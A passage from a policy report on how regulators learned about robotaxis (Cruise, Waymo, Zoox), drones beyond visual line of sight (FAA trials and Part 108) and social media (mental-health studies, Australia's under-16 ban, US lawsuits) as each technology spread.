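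Crash reporting is also uneven. Robotaxi operators own their cars and monitor them constantly, so they usually know about a crash at once. Level 2 systems are in millions of privately owned cars, some of which send the manufacturer almost no data. A company's duty to report begins only when it has notice of a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other from federal investigators after a month, although it was already collecting data from its cars for its own development work. Consumer Reports wants the duty to cover anything a company has the technical means to know.

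Federal regulators have better evidence on the few thousand cars that spread slowly than on the millions that spread fast. Who owns the cars probably explains more of this difference than how fast they spread, because a carmaker that sold only ten thousand poorly connected cars would also miss crashes.

### Cruise: a crash and an incomplete account

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Less than eight weeks later, on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

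Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging only from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

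The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its crash reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

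The regulators acted quickly, but they got the right evidence partly by luck, because two agencies shared information. Like the incumbent in Callander and Li's model, Cruise had reasons to keep quiet. A reporting duty helps only if someone can check the reports and punish omissions. The DMV also had an unusually easy remedy, since one company controlled every car and could park them all. Nobody could test whether a repaired Cruise car was safe in driverless service, because Cruise never got its driverless permits back.

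### Waymo: a fix that may not have worked

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that Waymo's cars were failing to stop. In December Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. A robotaxi recall can be just a software update, and Waymo said it had finished installing this one in mid-November.

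The crash order did not require reports of cars that passed a school bus without hitting anybody. School officials supplied much of the evidence of this fault instead, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

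On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. One incident suggests that software may be only part of the problem. The car stopped behind a school bus in Austin, received help from a human operator in Michigan and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

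Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre reports. This is mildly encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and issue one. A better measure would be how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met and what share they passed illegally. Waymo's records could probably show this, and NHTSA can demand them.

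NHTSA deserves credit for going back to check a remedy, but it took almost a year to open the inquiry, and Waymo has probably changed its software again in that time. Investigators will have to work out which version failed and whether it is still in use.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Many federal vehicle standards were written for cars with human drivers, and require equipment such as mirrors, a brake pedal and windshield wipers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a car with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, which cannot meet some of these standards. It had been giving free rides under an earlier NHTSA exemption for research and demonstrations, which did not allow it to charge fares.

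On 30 July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years. It decided the vehicles were at least as safe overall as ones that met its safety standards. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Zoox still needs state and local approval before it can charge passengers.

The form of the exemption matters more for regulatory learning than the number of cars. In the past, NHTSA rarely attached conditions to such exemptions, and when it did, they stayed the same for the life of the vehicle, which it found impractical for software that improves. Zoox instead has a permanent duty to accept oversight, while the detailed operating terms are in a separate authorization that the agency can change quickly. According to Carrier Management (2026), Zoox must report inappropriate stops on roads as well as crashes,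 and the agency can withdraw the exemption. This is a fairly pure form of adaptive regulation. One drawback, which Reason points out, is that if the agency develops its oversight around the first company it oversees this way, the result may suit that company better than its rivals.

NHTSA is also rewriting the old standards. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive, while keeping the required braking performance. This would help Tesla, which wants to sell its Cybercab without human controls. NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) raised the subject seven years earlier, so the effort to drop the pedal requirement has already taken longer than the time between the first desert race and the founding of Google's project.

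Standards for driving itself are further off. The federal regulatory agenda includes an entry, RIN 2127-AM99, on tests of "behavioral competencies", meaning what a car can do in traffic. The Office of Management and Budget lists it at the pre-rule stage, with a first request for public comment planned for October 2026. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants final requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), but the law firm Sidley notes in *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that even a proposed rule is a long way off. A three-year, $5 million research consortium meant to inform the standards, announced in July 2026 in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, would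 run past Morrison's deadline.

### Why there is still no driving test

Part of the answer is legal. A federal vehicle standard must be practicable and objective, and manufacturers certify their own cars against it. Morrison wants a company to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". That is easy to arrange for stopping distance but much harder for behaviour near a school bus, where the road, the weather, the children and the other drivers differ each time. If NHTSA publishes a fixed list of scenarios, companies can tune their software to pass them, and if it varies the scenarios unpredictably, the test may no longer be objective. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was still researching how to choose scenarios and what to measure.

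The agency also chose to wait. In December 2020 it asked the public what a safety framework should look like. Its notice included a section on drafting standards that keep pace with technology (NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020)). The carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation agreed with NHTSA that it was "too soon" to decide on new standards. Waiting was reasonable in 2020, when hardly any driverless cars carried passengers. But waiting helps only if the regulator learns in the meantime, and nearly six years later the next step is another request for comments.

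Politics also caused delays. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary national system of oversight five days before the Biden administration left office, and the agency withdrew the proposal under the next administration. Meanwhile, recalls and state permits dealt with the worst faults, which made the lack of a standard easier to tolerate.

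Other countries have avoided the legal problem by asking for a different kind of proof. In June 2026 the US voted with China, Japan and European countries for a UN regulation that relies heavily on monitoring after release and on a safety case, a manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe. This approach suits a technology that keeps changing, but it requires officials who can judge the argument, and it would be hard to turn into the pass-or-fail test that American law demands.

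Britain put the general standard into law before the details. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 says that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives, and hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. Parliament passed the act before any commercial driverless taxi service had started in Britain, so it settled who would be responsible while the industry was still small, much as Callander recommends. But "careful and competent" means little until officials fill in the details, and in 2025 the government did not expect the full system to be working until the second half of 2027.

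### Did slowness help?

The slow spread of self-driving cars clearly limited some harms. The fault that led a Cruise car to drag a pedestrian and the one that led Waymo cars to pass stopped school buses both came to light when the companies' fleets had a few thousand cars at most. If the 2016 forecasts had come true, the same faults could have been in hundreds of thousands of cars.

Slow deployment delays evidence on whether self-driving cars reduce deaths. US traffic crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 100 needs 50 years, while a fleet of 4,000 needs 15 months. This is learning by doing, as in Gans's model, and it favours a larger fleet. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, which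 it won't, and requires mileage data that the federal order does not collect.

The slow years were therefore most useful for finding faults that a few thousand cars could reveal. They were also the best chance to develop a driving test, but NHTSA made little use of it. That chance may now be ending, since Waymo planned to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, according to reports in October 2026.

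## Why are drone rules still late after more than a decade of trials?

Within a few years in the early 2010s, easy-to-fly camera drones became available to any American consumer, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no rules written for them. Businesses, however, had to ask permission for almost anything new, and they still do for many of the most useful flights. The FAA has overseen drone trials since it chose its first test sites in December 2013, but in early December 2026 it still had no general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which parcel delivery, pipeline inspection and disaster response depend on.

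The trials produced a lot of data, but the FAA seldom analysed it in a way that could support a rule, and most of it came from flights that could not help resolve the hardest safety question. Missing evidence explains only part of the delay, because a draft rule existed by autumn 2024 and has been going through reviews and public comments since.

### Missed deadlines since 2012

In 2012 Congress passed a law calling for a final rule on small drones by August 2014 and for drones to be safely integrated into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. In June 2014 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG 2014), which audits the FAA, warned that the agency would miss both dates because of unresolved technological, regulatory and privacy issues. The main technical barrier was that drones had little ability to detect and avoid other aircraft.

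In the meantime, the FAA let businesses apply individually for exemptions, on conditions such as keeping the drone in sight. It knew little about how these flights were going. DOT OIG (2016) found that inspectors mostly responded to incidents after someone reported them.

The FAA moved much faster on registration. In autumn 2015, with Christmas sales approaching, it took about two months to write a rule requiring owners to register their drones. In 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the rule for hobbyists because the 2012 statute barred the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft. Congress restored it that December.

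The small-drone rule, known as Part 107, came out in June 2016, almost two years late. It lets businesses fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without individual permission, as long as the pilot can see them. Riskier flights generally need a waiver. In January 2021 the FAA added a rule that allows some flights over people and at night, and another that requires drones to broadcast their identity and location ("remote identification"). Drone users had to comply with the remote identification rule from September 2023.

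Rules for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) took longer still. The FAA convened an advisory committee in June 2021, and the committee made 70 recommendations in March 2022. In 2024 Congress gave the FAA until 16 September of that year to propose a rule. The proposal, called Part 108, appeared on 7 August 2025. It would let a company fly in many places without asking permission again once the company had shown that its system meets safety standards.

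Congress also required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026. The FAA missed an earlier date set by an executive order. On 3 December, the final rule was still under review at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, where it had been since 10 July, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

### What the trials collected

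The best-known trial was the Integration Pilot Program, which ran from 2017 to 2020. Nine state, local and tribal governments worked with companies on more than 21,000 flights, delivering medical samples, inspecting power lines and sending drones to emergencies. FAA (2021) called the agency's approach "operations first". Much like a regulatory sandbox, it meant waiving existing rules to get drones flying, learning from the flights and writing permanent rules later.

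Its successor, BEYOND, began in October 2020 with eight of the nine governments and focused on flights beyond the pilot's sight. These made up 48,383 of the 70,563 flights recorded in the first phase, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*.

Waivers were a third source of evidence. From fiscal year 2019 through 2021, the FAA received 17,098 requests for waivers from Part 107, and applicants had to describe the hazards of each operation and how they would control them. The FAA approved about a fifth of the requests and denied 63%. Officials said most denials were for incomplete applications. But the FAA's guidance gave no examples of acceptable precautions for avoiding other aircraft. Officials said this was because they were still working out the requirements.

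### Why the data rarely reached a rule

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what happened to this information. GAO's *Drones* (2023) divides learning from experience into six steps and rates how far the FAA followed each. The first column covers a separate pilot of traffic-management software for drones.

| Step | Traffic-management pilot | Integration Pilot Program | BEYOND | Part 107 waivers |
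|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse it | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Check the lessons | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Record them | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Share them | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Apply them | No | No | No | Partly |

The FAA could not give GAO an example of a completed drone regulation shaped by lessons from the three trial programmes. The closest case was the rule on flights over people, which officials said they had based on earlier waivers, but they had no record of which lessons they had used.

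Some of the reasons were mundane. The waiver database had no field for marking the complex requests that had gone through a full safety assessment, so staff recorded this in a notes field that nobody could search. The FAA published the final report on the three-year Integration Pilot Program 14 months after the flights ended, a delay that officials blamed on a long review involving people outside the agency. The advisory committee on flights beyond the pilot's sight said it never received the report, and it wrote its recommendations without the trial's results.

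The FAA was also slow to decide what it wanted to know. DOT OIG (2022) found that problems with planning, data requirements and the agency's organisation had held back the Integration Pilot Program. The FAA's *Supporting Statement A* for BEYOND describes the flight reports as "not statistical in nature". Such reports can reveal unexpected problems but are a poor basis for estimating how often accidents happen.

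### Many flights, few of the right kind

The hardest question for Part 108 is whether a drone can avoid other aircraft when nobody is watching the sky around it. In most of the trial flights, the pilot could not see the drone, but a visual observer on the ground watched for other aircraft. Of more than 44,000 BEYOND flights out of the pilot's sight, fewer than 763 had no observer, according to *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025). Two other partnership programmes added about 80,000 flights out of the pilot's sight, all with observers.

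If 763 flights all ended safely, they would show with 95% confidence only that the accident rate was below about one in 250. At that rate, a company making a million deliveries a year could have nearly 4,000 accidents. The flights would provide even less evidence about collisions, because a drone that never meets another aircraft shows little about how well it would avoid one.

The true number of flights without observers may be higher. FAA records showed one operator always using observers, but the operator told the auditors that it had flown without them. The agency may therefore have had better evidence than it realised. Two participants accounted for 95% of the flights beyond the pilot's sight, so the data provide little evidence of how other operators would perform.

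The FAA's caution contributed to this shortage. It was reluctant to allow flights without observers until it had evidence that they were safe, but much of that evidence could come only from such flights. In Gans's model more use brings more evidence, but most of the extra drone use could not provide the evidence the FAA needed.

Evidence from at least one trial, in North Texas, did reach the FAA's proposed rule. In July 2024 the agency allowed several companies to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace, using shared traffic-management services. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that the FAA said in its 2025 proposal that this had shown that industry can run many parts of such a system itself. The evidence came from companies working in the conditions that the rule is meant to cover.

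The FAA also learned to give permission faster. It approved 26,870 operations beyond the pilot's sight in 2023, up from 1,229 in 2020, and cut the time to certify a drone delivery company from an average of two and a half years to between six and eight months. But permits help only the companies that hold them, and a newcomer cannot easily find out what the FAA has already accepted.

### How Europe wrote its rules

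The European Union adopted common drone rules in 2019 and began applying them at the end of 2020. They sort flights by risk into three categories:

- **Open:** low-risk flights, with a drone under 25 kilograms that stays within sight and below 120 metres. These need no permission.
- **Specific:** riskier flights, including most of those beyond the pilot's sight. The operator sends a risk assessment to its national aviation authority, or declares that it will follow a standard scenario that regulators have already published.
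- **Certified:** the riskiest flights, such as carrying passengers. These face requirements similar to those for ordinary aircraft.

Before it legislated, Europe settled how an operator should make its case for flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight, but not how safe the drone must be. The EU's aviation safety agency publishes an accepted method of risk assessment separately from the regulation, and can revise the method without a new law.

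In 2021 and 2022, two FAA advisory committees recommended similar standard scenarios and ready-made risk assessments for common flights, which the agency could have introduced before finishing Part 108. Officials agreed that these might speed up reviews, but as of January 2023 the FAA had no plan to write them. Officials also saw a legal obstacle, because a waiver is an exception to a rule and so is hard to standardise. The European rule itself provides for case-by-case permission.

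The European system also has limits. Many operators still need individual authorisation, and national authorities handle the applications. FAA officials told GAO that the United States was ahead of other countries, but nine of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed disagreed.

### What held Part 108 back

Weak evidence explains the early delays well. Pilots and others sent the FAA more than 6,000 drone reports between 2014 and 2018, but radar often misses small drones and pilots struggle to identify them, as AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans* describes. FAA officials also told GAO that a rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight would not be feasible until industry had a standard for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. A standards body published one for small drones in December 2022, so this obstacle had at least shrunk by the time Congress set its deadline.

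Aviation's low tolerance for accidents has contributed to the delay throughout. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board told GAO of only five confirmed mid-air collisions between drones and crewed aircraft in the US since 2006, though the FAA expected the country to have almost three million drones by the end of 2025. So few collisions could mean that the rules are stricter than necessary, or that they work.

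Today drones must give way to all other aircraft. Under the FAA's proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in many places. Hang-glider pilots object that they cannot easily see a drone or move out of its way. More than half of about 3,100 substantive comments on the proposal concerned right of way, according to DroneXL (2026), and the FAA reopened the comment period until February 2026 to hear more. Better flight data would help the FAA estimate the danger, but the agency would still have to decide who should pay for the equipment that reduces it.

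The proposal's treatment of risk is also open to criticism. Drones would not have to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position, except in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that population density measures who might be hurt on the ground but is a poor guide to the chance of a collision, because some sparsely populated areas have plenty of low-flying aircraft. The FAA might learn more about collision risk from a map of low-altitude air traffic than from another thousand drone deliveries.

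Security agencies worry instead about who is flying the drone. They helped delay the rule on flights over people because they wanted a way to identify drones first, and the FAA eventually issued that rule together with one on identification. Their worries have some basis, since the National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from a dozen in 2017. A safety trial with cooperative companies provides almost no evidence about people who ignore the rules. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Part 108 would require security checks on some staff and cybersecurity policies for operators.

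Procedure is the best explanation for the delay since 2024. Robbins, who represents the drone trade association AUVSI, told Congress that the draft stayed in the Transportation Department until mid-November 2024, two months after the proposal was due. The White House office then returned it to the FAA when the administration changed, and the FAA resubmitted it in May 2025, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. After publication, the law required the FAA to consider every substantive comment and answer the significant ones. These steps can improve a rule, and the argument over right of way suggests the comments were useful, but none of the steps required more trial flights.

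Drone technology also kept changing during these slow procedures. One industry representative told GAO that certifying a drone's design should not take three to five years, because its equipment could be outdated by then. The FAA awarded its first such certificate in September 2022, ten years after Congress first asked it to integrate drones into the airspace.

The FAA promised that by the end of May 2026 it would fix the problems DOT OIG found in BEYOND, including by putting all its data on flights beyond the pilot's sight in one searchable place. It sent the final rule to the White House less than six weeks after that deadline. On 27 August it announced BEYOND's second phase, with eight new government participants, revised performance measures and work on flights at airports and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). Those flights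 will come too late to shape the first version of Part 108, so their results will affect the rule only if the FAA amends it.

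## What happened when social media spread before anyone regulated it?

Drone companies needed the FAA's permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight, but social media companies could open to the public without asking anyone. Billions of people had accounts by the time most governments began to write rules. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the platforms did, partly because so many people joined so quickly that there were soon few non-users to compare with users. The first measured effects of the new rules are modest.

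### Fast growth under older laws

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college and admitted the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin report in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) that by September 2005 the first 100 colleges with access had 86 Facebook users for every 100 full-time undergraduates. The share of American adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). By 2021, 4.3 billion people worldwide had a social media account.

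The two American laws that mattered most were older than the social media platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires parental consent before a website collects personal data from a child under 13, but only if the site is aimed at children or actually knows that the user is one. Most platforms therefore asked for a date of birth, turned away anyone who gave an age under 13, and had little reason to check whether it was true. In 2024, Australia's online safety regulator questioned eight large services and found that many still relied only on the age users gave at sign-up, according to a statement carried by Medianet (2025).

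No American agency had to approve a social media product before launch or monitor its effects on health afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, could punish companies that deceived their users, and in 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking earlier promises about privacy. It could also order companies to answer questions for a study, and it sent such orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, almost 17 years after Facebook opened. Its staff published a report in September 2024, mainly about how the companies handled personal data.

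### A natural experiment that waited 14 years

Some of the best evidence on social media's early effects comes from Facebook's staggered rollout to colleges. Braghieri and colleagues compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gotten Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between colleges and of anything that affected all students alike, such as a recession. They combined launch dates for 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

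After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health among students rose by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect was larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus. The average change is small, but among ten million students, a two-percentage-point rise would mean 200,000 more with depression.

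The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed parallel trends at colleges that got it early and those that got it late. More selective colleges got access first, and their students started with worse mental health, so this assumption could be wrong, though the result held up in several checks. The survey also did not ask whether students used Facebook, and the average response rate was 37%. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a critique of the study, points out that early Facebook had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The study therefore measures the effect of a website that was very different by the time the results came out.

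The results came out in November 2022, although students had completed the last surveys used in the analysis in spring 2008. No public body had the job of doing this analysis. Braghieri and colleagues had to reconstruct most of the dates when Facebook launched at each college from archived copies of its front page. The survey's organisers also revised it heavily after spring 2008, which makes later answers hard to compare with earlier ones. A regulator with the power to request the launch dates from Facebook might have had a rough answer by 2009, when the site had a few hundred million users.

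### Paying people to leave

Even after almost everyone has joined a social network, researchers can study its effects by paying some people to leave. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid a random group of American Facebook users $102 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in autumn 2018. Compared with users who stayed, those who left gained about an hour a day, spent some of it with friends and family, and reported well-being that was 0.09 standard deviations higher. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the experiment, they used Facebook about 23% less than the others.

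The participants were adults who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for $102, so the result may not apply to people who are more attached to it. They also knew they were in an experiment, which can affect how people describe their mood.

Detecting small effects requires many participants. A simple trial needs about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.085 standard deviations. In a larger experiment, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 US election, leaving Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Academics ran the experiment in partnership with Meta, which owns both platforms, and published these results in 2025.

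Even a very large trial of this kind removes individuals from a network that everyone around them still uses. Suppose Facebook makes social life on a campus three points worse for everyone, because students stop organising things in person, but makes each user's own life one point better, because users see the invitations. A student paid to leave Facebook ends up one point worse off, so the trial suggests that Facebook is good for students, even though every user is two points worse off than before Facebook came.

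There is some evidence that real students are in this position. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, and the average was about $59. The same students would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, give it up. A trial in Bradford, England, is designed to capture such group effects by having whole school year groups cut down on social media together.

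The Facebook study did capture effects on a whole community, because each college got access all at once. But researchers had less than two years in which to compare colleges with and without access, since the vast majority of American colleges had it by the end of 2005.

Surveys comparing users with non-users also become less informative as a product spreads. If a share $p$ of the people surveyed use the product, the precision of the comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$. For the same precision, a survey needs about five times as many people when 95% are users as when half are. The remaining 5% are also likely to be unusual in other ways, such as having strict parents or being ill. In Gans's model, more use brings more evidence, but here the final rise in adoption left few non-users to compare against.

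### The dispute over teenagers

Most of the public argument is about teenagers, who have been studied in fewer experiments. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in After Babel, the newsletter founded by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, draws partly on testimony from parents, teachers and clinicians. It cites a 2025 survey in which 44% of American parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. Parents may notice things that questionnaires miss, but news coverage may influence their views, and they cannot easily separate the effects of social media from those of other changes in their children's lives.

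Sceptics point out that the correlations are small. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being in several large surveys. This makes a large average effect unlikely, but a minority could still be seriously harmed. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, describe the evidence as largely correlational, with associations that are often weak and vary with the child, the content and how the child uses it.

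The disagreement is partly about which studies to trust. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) observe that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Reviewers usually trust the trials more and conclude that people are worrying too much. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that trials also rest on assumptions that social media can violate. For example, trials assume that treating one person doesn't affect another, but on a social network it usually does.

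In 2023 the US Surgeon General said there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. Later that year a National Academies committee found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Both statements can be true, but they differ mainly on whether the companies or their critics should have to prove their case, and more studies of the same kind would not settle that.

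### Evidence in private hands

The platforms had much better data than outside researchers. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made "body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that some findings came from as few as 40 teenagers. The slides were therefore weak evidence of how much harm Instagram did, but they showed that the company had been studying the question for years without publishing its results.

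Journalists and researchers later lost some of their access to platform data. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. In August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading. Its replacement admits approved academic and non-profit researchers but excludes most newsrooms.

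In a 2025 article in *Science*, Orben and J. Nathan Matias describe a "negative feedback cycle". According to the University of Cambridge's summary, companies underfund safety research, and independent scientists lack the money and data to do it themselves. Good evidence then comes too late for governments to act, which leaves companies with little reason to fund more research. Matias adds that products change daily or weekly, so a study can be out of date before it is finished.

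Their remedy is "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold of proof for testing possible fixes. The threshold would fall further if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests, which would give companies a reason to share their data. Regulators would sometimes act on poor evidence, but they would be testing interventions, which are easier to abandon than permanent rules.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, requires them to assess the risks of their services, pay for independent audits and give vetted researchers data for studying those risks. But the detailed rules on access to non-public data took effect only in October 2025. That December the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

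### Late rules and their first results

The Digital Services Act has had at least one quick success. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, and the European Commission opened a case because TikTok had not submitted an assessment. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August promised to withdraw them permanently. This was much easier with a weeks-old feature in two countries than it would be with endless scrolling, which hundreds of millions of people use.

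Britain published its plan for an online safety law in April 2019, passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023 and brought its main child-protection duties into force in July 2025, more than six years after publishing the plan. Barnes and colleagues note that in June 2026 the government announced plans to go further and stop platforms from offering services to under-16s. The earlier duties had then been in force for less than a year, which left little time to find out what they had achieved.

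Australia was the first country to require social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 just before the ban and plans to follow them for two years. *Early days, early insights* (2026), its first report on the ban, covers the 803 children under 16 who answered again after three months. In a separate study, Barnes and colleagues followed 408 adolescents.

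| Measure | Before the ban | Three months after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10–15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% | eSafety Commissioner |
| Children aged 10–15 who used a restricted platform | 85.9% | 81.5% | eSafety Commissioner |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% | eSafety Commissioner |
| Daily social media use, ages 14–15 | 78% | 69% | Barnes and colleagues |
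| Daily social media use, over 16 | 80% | 89% | Barnes and colleagues |

Far more children used the platforms than had accounts, since people can watch some content without logging in or use someone else's account. Half of those who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. More parents were unaware of their children's use than before, which could be an early side effect of the ban. Most children said the ban had made no difference to them.

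The regulator's survey compares the same children before and after the ban, with no comparison group that the ban didn't cover. Barnes and colleagues compared teenagers just under 16, who may not hold accounts, with those just over 16, who may. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in use at 16 would probably be due to the law, but the study found no clear sign of one.

That result is weaker evidence against the ban than it looks. Barnes and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. The ban may also affect 16-year-olds, who may use Snapchat less if their younger friends have left. The main problem was that most under-16s still used the restricted platforms, so the study provides little evidence about what a well-enforced ban would do.

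Enforcement has been catching up since then. Australia's regulator said in March that it was investigating five platforms, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Reuters' *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms* (2026) reports that the government also planned to let the regulator compel companies to provide evidence of what they had done to keep under-16s out. That power would have been more useful from the first day. By then France's National Assembly had passed a similar ban for under-15s, and several other countries were considering one.

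In the United States, juries have done some of what regulators did not. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states. Jury selection began in October for another trial, against Meta and Snap.

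The plaintiffs in these cases have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over design features such as endless scrolling instead of what users posted. Lawsuits also let plaintiffs demand internal documents, a power that health officials never had over these companies. But a jury decides whether a product harmed a particular person, not how much it harms teenagers in general, and a settlement ends the case without answering either question.

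### Would earlier rules have been better?

Defenders of the long wait can point to the rules that American politicians tried to write. The 1996 law that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, and the Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997 because it restricted too much lawful speech among adults. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have made many schools and libraries block social networking sites, but the bill died in the Senate. Its sponsors worried about strangers contacting children, while much of today's concern is about feeds, comparison with friends and time spent on social media. Like the railway authorities who feared speed, they might have regulated the wrong danger.

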